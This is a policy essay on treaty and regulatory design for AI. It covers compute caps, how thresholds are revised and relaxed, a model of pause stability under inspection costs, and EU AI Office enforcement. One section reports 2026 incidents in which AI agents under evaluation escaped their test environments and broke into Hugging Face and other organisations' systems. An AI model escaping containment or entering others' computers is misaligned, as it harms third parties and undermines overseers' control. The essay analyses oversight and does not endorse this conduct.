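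The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it at least nine months before the period ends, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. Under the text at ai-act-law.eu, the power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the end. Either body can also revoke the power at any time or block a particular change within a few months of its adoption.

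The power continues after the five-year term unless one of the two institutions ends it, which either can do without the other's agreement. For a technical number, this seems better than a strict sunset clause, under which a missed vote would freeze the threshold while algorithms kept improving. It would be harder to copy internationally, because it relies on the EU's member states already accepting law made by common institutions.

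### The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft

Scher and colleagues would let technical staff change numerical limits almost immediately. In their proposal, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body for four years and can recall them. The Technical Body can require tests of any model trained under the limits, to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now yields. It also maintains the whitelist and can order a pause in a training run that shows worrying behaviour.

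The body can propose new FLOP thresholds, and either Council member can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes expire after 30 days unless both Council members approve them. The other parties to the treaty have no vote on any of these changes. Even formal amendments take effect once the United States and China agree.

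The case for such speed is that a sudden invention could make a threshold obsolete in weeks. But the draft leaves some gaps. It refers to ordinary changes both as proposals and as decisions subject to a veto, so it is unclear whether they take effect unless someone objects or only after both members approve. It doesn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again on the thirty-first day. It also allows exemptions, even above the cap, for activities that the Director-General considers safe.

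The emergency power is also dangerous because Article XII could allow other states to use force against a run that breaks the new limit. If the Director-General lowered the cap overnight, a run that was lawful the day before could expose a country to attack. The treaty should give existing runs time to stop, and should not let anyone use force over a temporary threshold that the Council has not confirmed.

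### Whether a power to revise removes the limits

A sceptical parliament could object that a body with the power to set its own threshold does not have a bounded mandate, because 10^24 would only be a starting point that the body could change. The MIRI draft does not prevent this, since it sets no minimum or maximum for any threshold.

The body's reach could grow even if officials never abused their power. Suppose the staff do exactly what the governments wanted and keep the permitted level of capability constant. If efficiency tripled each year, after 4.2 years they would have to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP and the monitoring threshold to 10^20, which a single H100 can pass in a little over a day. A body that began by watching data centres would then have to watch individual chips, even though its purpose hadn't changed. Scher and colleagues expect that continued progress would eventually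 make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is part of their case for restricting research.

Drafters can answer the complaint about the mandate by setting a floor and a ceiling for the cap. If the body may move the cap only between 10^23 and 10^24, a parliament knows the strictest and the loosest rule it is agreeing to, and anything outside that range needs an amendment. Algorithms would still improve, however. If their efficiency tripled each year, the staff would use up that tenfold range in about two years, and if it grew sixfold each year, in under 16 months. After that, the governments would have to choose between inspecting much smaller computers and accepting more capable models.

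A veto also confines the body, but here it favors looser limits. Blocking a change to an ordinary rule leaves that rule as strict as it was, but the training cap keeps getting looser unless it is cut, so either the United States or China could relax the treaty by blocking a cut.

Drafters can fix this by making the cap fall on a schedule unless the members vote to stop it. The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol* did this with its 50 percent cut, which would apply unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. A clause for a training cap could read:

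> The training cap is 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring line is one hundredth of the cap. On each anniversary of this treaty the cap shall fall to one third of its previous level, but not below 10^23, unless two thirds of the members vote to set another level between 10^23 and 10^24. Exemptions may not exceed 10^24. Only an amendment may set a level outside this range.

If the United States and China insisted on a veto over that vote, they could use it only to keep the cap falling on schedule. The cap would reach its floor on the third anniversary. The schedule could prove too strict, because if a research ban worked, the cap would fall faster than algorithms improved. The members would then need enough votes to hold the cap where it was. Raising the cap above its starting level is a separate decision that depends on whether the danger has changed.

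Numerical bounds do not work for the definition of restricted research, which the draft lets the same officials change under the same emergency power. A phrase like "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) cannot be given a floor or ceiling, and a small change in how officials read it could stop a laboratory's work. The parliament's objection seems right here. If governments want a research ban at all, they could list the prohibited categories in the treaty and let the staff clarify or remove them, but require a vote of the members to add one.

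## Deciding when a cap on AI training should be relaxed

Lowering the cap as algorithms improve keeps it about as strict as it was at the start, but to raise it, the members have to conclude that larger training runs have become safe enough to allow. On the lake, the governments might lift the horsepower limit once they have roped off the swimming areas. They could make the ropes a condition in the agreement, name a year by which the ropes should be up, or leave the decision to later governments.

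Finke uses the term relaxation condition for an event or finding that allows members to raise the cap. He expects a series of increases, and notes that a large enough one would amount to ending the agreement. The published proposals range in duration from five years to no planned end, largely because their authors disagree about what has to happen before the cap can safely rise.

### Halting until superintelligence is safe

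Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest several signs that this point has been reached. Researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would have been solving problems for years, and experts would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project would develop AI with due caution. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

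Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they think it might not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how difficult alignment is, and it is hard to be confident that a proposed solution works. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment and misuse. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement built for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter halt later. Extending a short halt is harder, as governments have found when renewing other measures required a unanimous vote.

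Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to finish the alignment research much sooner. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need those systems to be aligned already, or need a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues would instead stop development before AI can automate AI research, which makes a long halt more likely because humans would have to do most of the alignment research.

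The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has unlimited duration, as does the revised version by Scher and colleagues. Their withdrawal clauses use wording from older arms control treaties, but the conditions for leaving are much stricter. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, surrender its AI hardware, and help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards.

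Scher and colleagues want this barrier because one country's departure could start a new race. But a government that leaves to build superintelligence is unlikely to spend its last year as a member handing over the hardware. It would more likely cheat, or leave without following the procedure. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that would not depend on that government's cooperation, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or placing key data centres in third countries where others could seize them.

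The suggested safety conditions appear in the essay by Scher and colleagues but not in the draft's articles on duration and revision. Scher and colleagues say that requiring both American and Chinese consent to any amendment protects against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. The requirement also lets either country keep the halt in place after the other is satisfied that the danger has passed. If the drafters want the safety conditions to count, they should put them in the treaty and name the people who will judge whether they have been met.

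### A pause with a planned restart

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the economist Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

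*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives two reasons the plan does not recommend a complete and permanent pause. Such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the great powers were worse. It also could not stop every secret project, and the risk that one succeeds grows with time. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In a reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors conceded that a permanent pause might even be better.

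In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the alignment research. He thinks a few years might be enough with a vast number of human-level AI researchers running at a hundred times human speed, provided they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. He and Scher and colleagues agree that humans working alone would probably need a long time, but they disagree about whether to build the AI researchers first. Kokotajlo does not claim that building them first is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and that the people who wrote the plan see a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

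Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, with no single global regulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* claims that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and that China could be equally confident about American chips.

The pause could also continue past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved, so the planned restart is not automatic. It is less clear who would decide whether alignment had been solved. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement as only a transparency mechanism that leaves bans to whichever countries have the most bargaining power. Kokotajlo sees the constant bargaining as realistic and compares it to the daily contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. That contact worked while the two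 countries shared an enemy. If Washington wanted to restart in 2038 and Beijing did not, Plan A would give them the facts and a channel for talks, but no rule for settling the disagreement.

### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke would start with a five-year cap, during which the members would set up a new organisation to write the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The members would then have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects some governments to worry more about AI than others and does not want the organisation to impose rules that are too lax or too strict. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

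The members might also fail to agree on the extension, and then the cap would lapse. A government that wanted the cap to end would only have to keep rejecting the conditions until it expired. Finke assumes that the members are the NATO countries and China, 33 governments in all. If each were 99 percent likely to accept the conditions and decided independently, all 33 would accept only 72 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, the chance falls to 18 percent. Finke suggests that it could be enough for a chosen group of members to agree, which would help, though the group would surely include the United States and China.

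He would let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when it learned of the project could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside state could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

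That reasoning assumes that reaching the cap takes roughly a whole frontier data centre. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI drafts, 1,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would reach the limit in about 23 days, and an outsider could probably install them in an existing building. Four months would then be too slow for Finke's purpose. The 12-month notice period in the MIRI drafts is instead meant to give inspectors time to dismantle the departing state's hardware. Drafters should therefore decide what the notice period is for before choosing its length.

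### The Intelsat precedent

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes another precedent for agreeing on the permanent terms later. Intelsat built the first global network of commercial communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in August 1964 under an interim agreement, before anyone knew how the technology or the market would develop. The American company Comsat managed the system and held about 61 percent of the shares.

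The members planned to have permanent arrangements in place by the start of 1970, but negotiations ran until 1971 and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes, so the United States lost its majority. The three-year delay did little harm because the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it.

Finke's five-year agreement could use the same rule so that the cap survives a missed deadline. However, MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build advanced AI, not for a cap on it. Intelsat's members gained telephone and television service while they negotiated, whereas members of an AI agreement would give something up every year. A country that liked the interim cap would also have little reason to finish the talks. The United States had a similar advantage in Intelsat and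 still gave up its majority to keep other countries in a system it wanted them to use.

| Proposal | Planned length | What loosens or ends the limit | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Agreement between the United States and China, ideally once safety conditions are met | 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Treaty from If Anyone Builds It | Unlimited | No condition in the article on duration | The same |
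| Finke | Five years, with a possible extension of two | Conditions that a new organisation writes and the members accept; otherwise the agreement ends | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Plan A | Pause from 2035 to 2040, longer if alignment is unsolved | Continuing talks between governments | No notice period; if the deal breaks down, members destroy data centres built since it began |

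### Seven kinds of condition

Finke grades seven kinds of relaxation condition on four qualities. He ranks accuracy first, meaning that the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Second is how much control the condition leaves to each state. Third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when members have met the condition, and fourth is how well it has worked in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

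| Condition | Accuracy | State control | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
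| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

All of these grades are judgments, as Finke acknowledges. He did not survey governments or score past treaties to reach them. One grade is inconsistent, since his text rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low and his table rates it as medium.

Some other grades seem generous. He gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, although he writes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. If only weaker models exist during the pause, a year without incidents shows little about what stronger ones would do, so the medium grade for accuracy is hard to defend.

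Better preparedness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, but it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. The members could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. This question addresses the danger directly, but governments might reject the answer because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council or want to be more cautious.

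Narrower tests are easier to judge. Finke considers mathematical proofs that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, though he notes that many developers treat such proofs as out of reach. He also considers a full catalogue of the concepts inside a model that explain what it does. A more practical test would be to pay people to try to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on ten test cases, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The public challenge showed that relaxing a cap based on the first trial would have been premature, so a drafter should require repeated tests by new people. Finke does not think any of these tests would be sufficient by itself.

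Scher and colleagues also suggest a global AI project as one condition for relaxing the cap. The project would reduce the pressure to race, but it would still have to decide when its own work was safe. Finke worries that governments may not want to create something so powerful. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

Some people would never relax the cap, because they think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. At the other extreme, a state's right to withdraw protects its freedom but has almost nothing to do with safety. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, and its withdrawal did not depend on whether the limits had served their purpose.

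Finke recommends waiting to write the conditions for relaxing the cap, following the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members committed mainly to research, and agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, he would impose the cap at once and postpone only the conditions. That seems right, since researchers would learn during the pause which tests are useful. But he does not grade this option for accuracy or verifiability, and nobody can until the conditions exist. Members would also have to accept the cap without knowing what would lift it.

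### Why time to respond runs out during a pause

Each of these proposals assumes that the pause holds while researchers do their work. Gan examines whether it would, with a model in which two rival countries stop improving their AI at the same time. The follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this help fades as it closes the gap. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag. If the follower starts a secret programme, the leader has those 12 months to find out and restart its own programme.

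During the pause, the AI in both countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later has to make the same progress but has more chips. After a year of pause it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. The response window shrinks even though neither country has broken the rules and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

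Whether the agreement survives then depends on the cost of inspections. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. A cheat that inspectors catch in time falls back to 1.0. If they have a 32 percent chance of catching it, cheating pays about the same on average as cooperating:

> 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

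Inspectors need that 32 percent chance within the response window, so if the window halves, they have to be twice as likely to find a secret programme in any given month. Gan measures monitoring in expected findings per month, and the minimum that deters cheating is:

> 0.383 / response window in months

Each unit of monitoring costs a country 27. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches that level 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

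In Gan's model of a 36-month pause, two changes make cooperation last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and it holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8, the last point the model covers. The model stops there because a country that started cheating later would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

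These dates come from illustrative inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to national survival and strategic control. The dates also shift when the inputs change. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement cannot start at the baseline cost. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from his own scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a secret advance, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

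Even when cooperation holds in the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Governments that fear superintelligence would probably want that chance to be lower. To cut it to 10 percent at the start of the pause, they would need about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

### Testing a five-year pause

Gan's equation for the follower's progress can be extended to a five-year case, which he does not run. The first three catch-up times in the table below are his, and the rest are calculated from his equation and inputs. If the leader could restart at once, cooperation would still hold up to the monitoring cost in the last column, which is given as a share of his baseline cost.

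| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Highest monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 174% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 125% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 83% |
| 36 | 3.5 | 51% |
| 48 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 58 | 1.2 | 18% |

At the baseline cost, cooperation would still fail at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five years. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until about month 36, because the longer pause removes the early restart that ended Gan's calculation. Adding the matched safety research, with the same effect on risk as in his example, would extend it to about month 42. Without that research, monitoring would have to cost less than a fifth of the baseline for cooperation to last almost the full five years. Cheap inspections would not be enough if governments were slow, because a leader that needed two months to restart would have no time left by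 month 48, whatever it spent.

Finke's proposal fits this test fairly well, since he also assumes a five-year limit and an American lead of about seven months. But his cap lets both countries keep improving their models below it, whereas Gan freezes them completely. Plan A fits less well because it pauses at a much higher level of capability, after several countries have caught up with the leader. Cooperation ends sooner in Gan's version for equal rivals. It lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and never starts if a six-month lead is decisive. Kokotajlo's team argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but that is much less reassuring once the open projects stop advancing.

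The model may also be too pessimistic. It treats the moment when a secret programme passes the paused leader as decisive, but in Gan's own calculation the leader can still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, reaching that point at month 39.6 even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The model covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to meet repeatedly may have more reason to cooperate.

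Gan estimates that the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it does not, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent. The figures also assume that safety research progresses steadily, at a rate Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk. Scher and colleagues doubt that progress would be steady, so the model cannot show whether five years would be enough to solve alignment.

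### Limiting chips as well as training

The response window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a drafter could limit that growth. If both countries increased their total compute by only 10 percent a year, the leader would still have about 13 months to respond at the end of the fifth year under Gan's equation. In the model, this helps a five-year pause more than halving the cost of monitoring. But the limit would also restrict the use of existing models, which run on the same chips, and chip makers would lose most of their expected sales. It would also have to cover secret chips, which are the hardest to count.

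Plan A would let compute grow and reverse the growth if the deal failed. Kokotajlo wants members to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, because otherwise a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Destroying the new data centres would slow an open race but do little about a secret programme that had already used them, and a government that had just discovered such a programme might not want to destroy its own new data centres. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of compute from the start, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

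For a cap on training, the members could combine an interim agreement on the Intelsat pattern with a limit on chips:

> The cap shall stay in force until the members adopt conditions for relaxing it. The organisation shall publish draft conditions within three years. The members shall then vote on them at least once a year until two thirds accept a version. After that, the cap may rise by no more than a factor of three at a time, and only when the organisation has certified that the conditions are met. Until the first increase, no member may add more than 10 percent a year to its total AI compute.

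The yearly vote puts some pressure on governments that would be content to keep the interim cap, and the cap stays in place if the vote fails. Small increases also let the organisation test the new models before it allows larger ones. A country that wants to race could still refuse every version of the conditions, but it would remain bound by the cap unless it openly left the agreement.

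## Writing a mandate for rules on AI deployment

A training cap limits which models people can build, but not how they use them. On the lake, an inspector can measure an engine in a few minutes, and the result stays valid until the owner changes the engine. If the three governments also banned speeding near swimmers, the inspectors would have to watch the boats all summer, because an owner who drives carefully in June may speed in July.

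### Why the work has no natural end

A training run ends at a known moment. After that, the developer updates the model, connects it to new tools and lets it act on its own for longer, and other companies build products on it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

A body that oversees deployment therefore has an ongoing condition to maintain, and an end date would only set a day when inspectors stop checking systems that are still running. Drafters can still limit the body's task, means and responses, and put end dates on individual rules.

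The limit on the task matters most, because the body's workload depends on what triggers a check. As an invented example, suppose 30 developers each offer four models and update every model monthly, and an evaluation takes three people ten days:

> 30 developers × 4 models × 12 updates × 3 people × 10 days = 43,200 person-days a year

Evaluating each model 12 times a year would take 216 evaluators, each working 200 days a year. Evaluating each model once a year would take only 18, but a dangerous update could be in use for most of a year before anyone tests it. A compromise would be to require a new evaluation when a developer gives a model a listed ability, such as running its own code on outside computers.

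### The European Commission's powers

The European Union (EU) has the closest thing to an international enforcer of deployment rules. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and has no end date. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It does this through its AI Office, which is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency.

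The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. They must test their models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

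Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

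Before using the second or third power, the Office can hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company would exceed 9 billion euros. No member state can veto a fine, though the developer can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

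According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the 60-member panel can send the Commission an alert about a model. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers or to place the model in the stricter class. The law has no fixed term, but the experts serve renewable terms of 24 months.

This mandate has no time limit, but it limits how the Commission can respond. It can't seize chips or shut down a data centre abroad. The Commission's leverage comes from the size of the European market, which developers want to sell to. An international body would have no market of its own, so its members would have to agree to close theirs to violators.

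### The AI Office's staff and budget

In 2026 the European Commission told the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. In August 2026 the Office requested information from more than 30 companies, so it has little more than one member of the safety unit for each.

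Christoph thinks the Office has far too few people for its task, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. A member of the European Parliament had asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the Office's funding in 2025 as 46.5 million euros, less than half of the 100 million pounds with which Britain started its own AI safety institute. (The British institute enforces nothing.)

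The Office has meanwhile gained new work. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November that the Office planned to hire another 53 people because the Commission wanted to centralise more enforcement there. Amendments in 2026 then made the Office responsible for many products that developers build on their own models and for AI inside very large online platforms. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities and the AI Office have enforced that ban since 2 December 2026, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

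The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Legislators can therefore enlarge or delay parts of an open-ended mandate, and the enforcer's budget may not change to match. A drafter could require any amendment that adds a task to state how many staff the task needs and who will pay for them.

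Developers that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can expect fewer questions from it than those that didn't, which saves staff time. This is sensible for a small office, but a signature is weak evidence of safety, since the first two companies to face a serious inquiry had both signed.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of the most powerful models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Chinese companies also received requests, Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean the Commission suspects a violation.

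The first real test came from accidents in laboratories. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

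Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

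Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, explained to reporters in Lisbon why the Commission had again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a deployment mandate should also require them to keep activity logs that inspectors can check.

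In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not found a violation or imposed a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

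Critics can fairly call this slow. A trade group for small technology firms complained in August that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official told the same outlet that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. In the Office's defence, it gained its powers only after the July break-in and sent its first requests within about three weeks.

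The Commission may enforce its AI rules as slowly as it has enforced its law on online platforms. It opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of 120 million euros, two years later. An AI developer would probably replace its model several times during a case that long. A body that enforces deployment rules therefore needs to be able to contain a danger before it decides who was at fault. The EU's power to require developers to reduce a serious risk could serve this purpose if the Commission is willing to use it early.

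Its willingness is uncertain partly because the largest developers are American. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. No single member state can veto a case, but a trade dispute that affects them all could still threaten it.

### When deployment begins

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the July incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their models were still in the laboratory when the incidents began, and that most of the Act's duties therefore did not apply.

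A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad reading to lead to a legal fight. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

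The official's reading makes practical sense, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But under that reading, a developer learns that the law applied only after the escape, when it is too late to prepare. A new mandate could avoid the dispute by defining deployment by what a system can reach:

> A developer deploys a system when it lets anyone outside the company use the system, or when the system acts on computers that belong to others, whether or not the developer intended this. Before testing a system capable of such action, a developer shall show the regulator how it will contain the system.

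The second sentence would bring regulators into research, and developers would object to that, but it would cover only tests of systems that could do damage if they got out. The drafters would have to list the abilities that make a system this dangerous, or a regulator could eventually claim that the rule covers every experiment.

### Reviews that do not end the mandate

The AI Act has review clauses but no general sunset clause. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, the Commission must also evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. By August 2031, it must assess enforcement again.

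The 2028 review comes two years after enforcement began, which should be long enough to show whether the Office can do its job. But if the review finds the Office needs more staff, nothing obliges the EU to provide them. The Commission also evaluates its own department, and it has reasons to defend its record and to ask for a larger budget. A drafter could give the review to outside auditors and require the budget authority to answer their recommendations within a fixed time.

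If a sunset clause closed a weak office because governments could not agree on how to fix it, companies would keep using the models without supervision. For deployment, it seems safer to let the body continue and give end dates to the rules most likely to become outdated, such as a test that every model has to pass.

### Certifying regulators, as in aviation

An international body could avoid most of the EU's workload by checking national regulators instead of AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how a certification scheme that Trager and his colleagues proposed in 2023 would do this. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Developers would need a licence from their own government to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud companies could refuse service to unlicensed developers.

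This closely resembles how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation regulators. Since 1999 it has checked whether each state has the laws, trained inspectors and procedures to supervise its own airlines, rather than inspecting every airline itself. It publishes serious failings, and although it can't ground a plane, other countries use its findings to decide whose airlines to admit.

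ICAO got Thailand to fix its airline certification without any power to punish, because other states controlled access to routes that Thai airlines wanted. In 2015 ICAO auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly certified the country's airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later downgraded its own rating of Thailand, which stopped the carriers from opening new American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified the airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

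A good audit score shows that a regulator has sound procedures, but that regulator can still approve an unsafe product, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. ICAO had rated American oversight well above the world average, yet the US regulator approved the plane with a dangerous flight-control system, and other regulators largely relied on that approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. National regulators then grounded the plane, with China acting two days before the United States.

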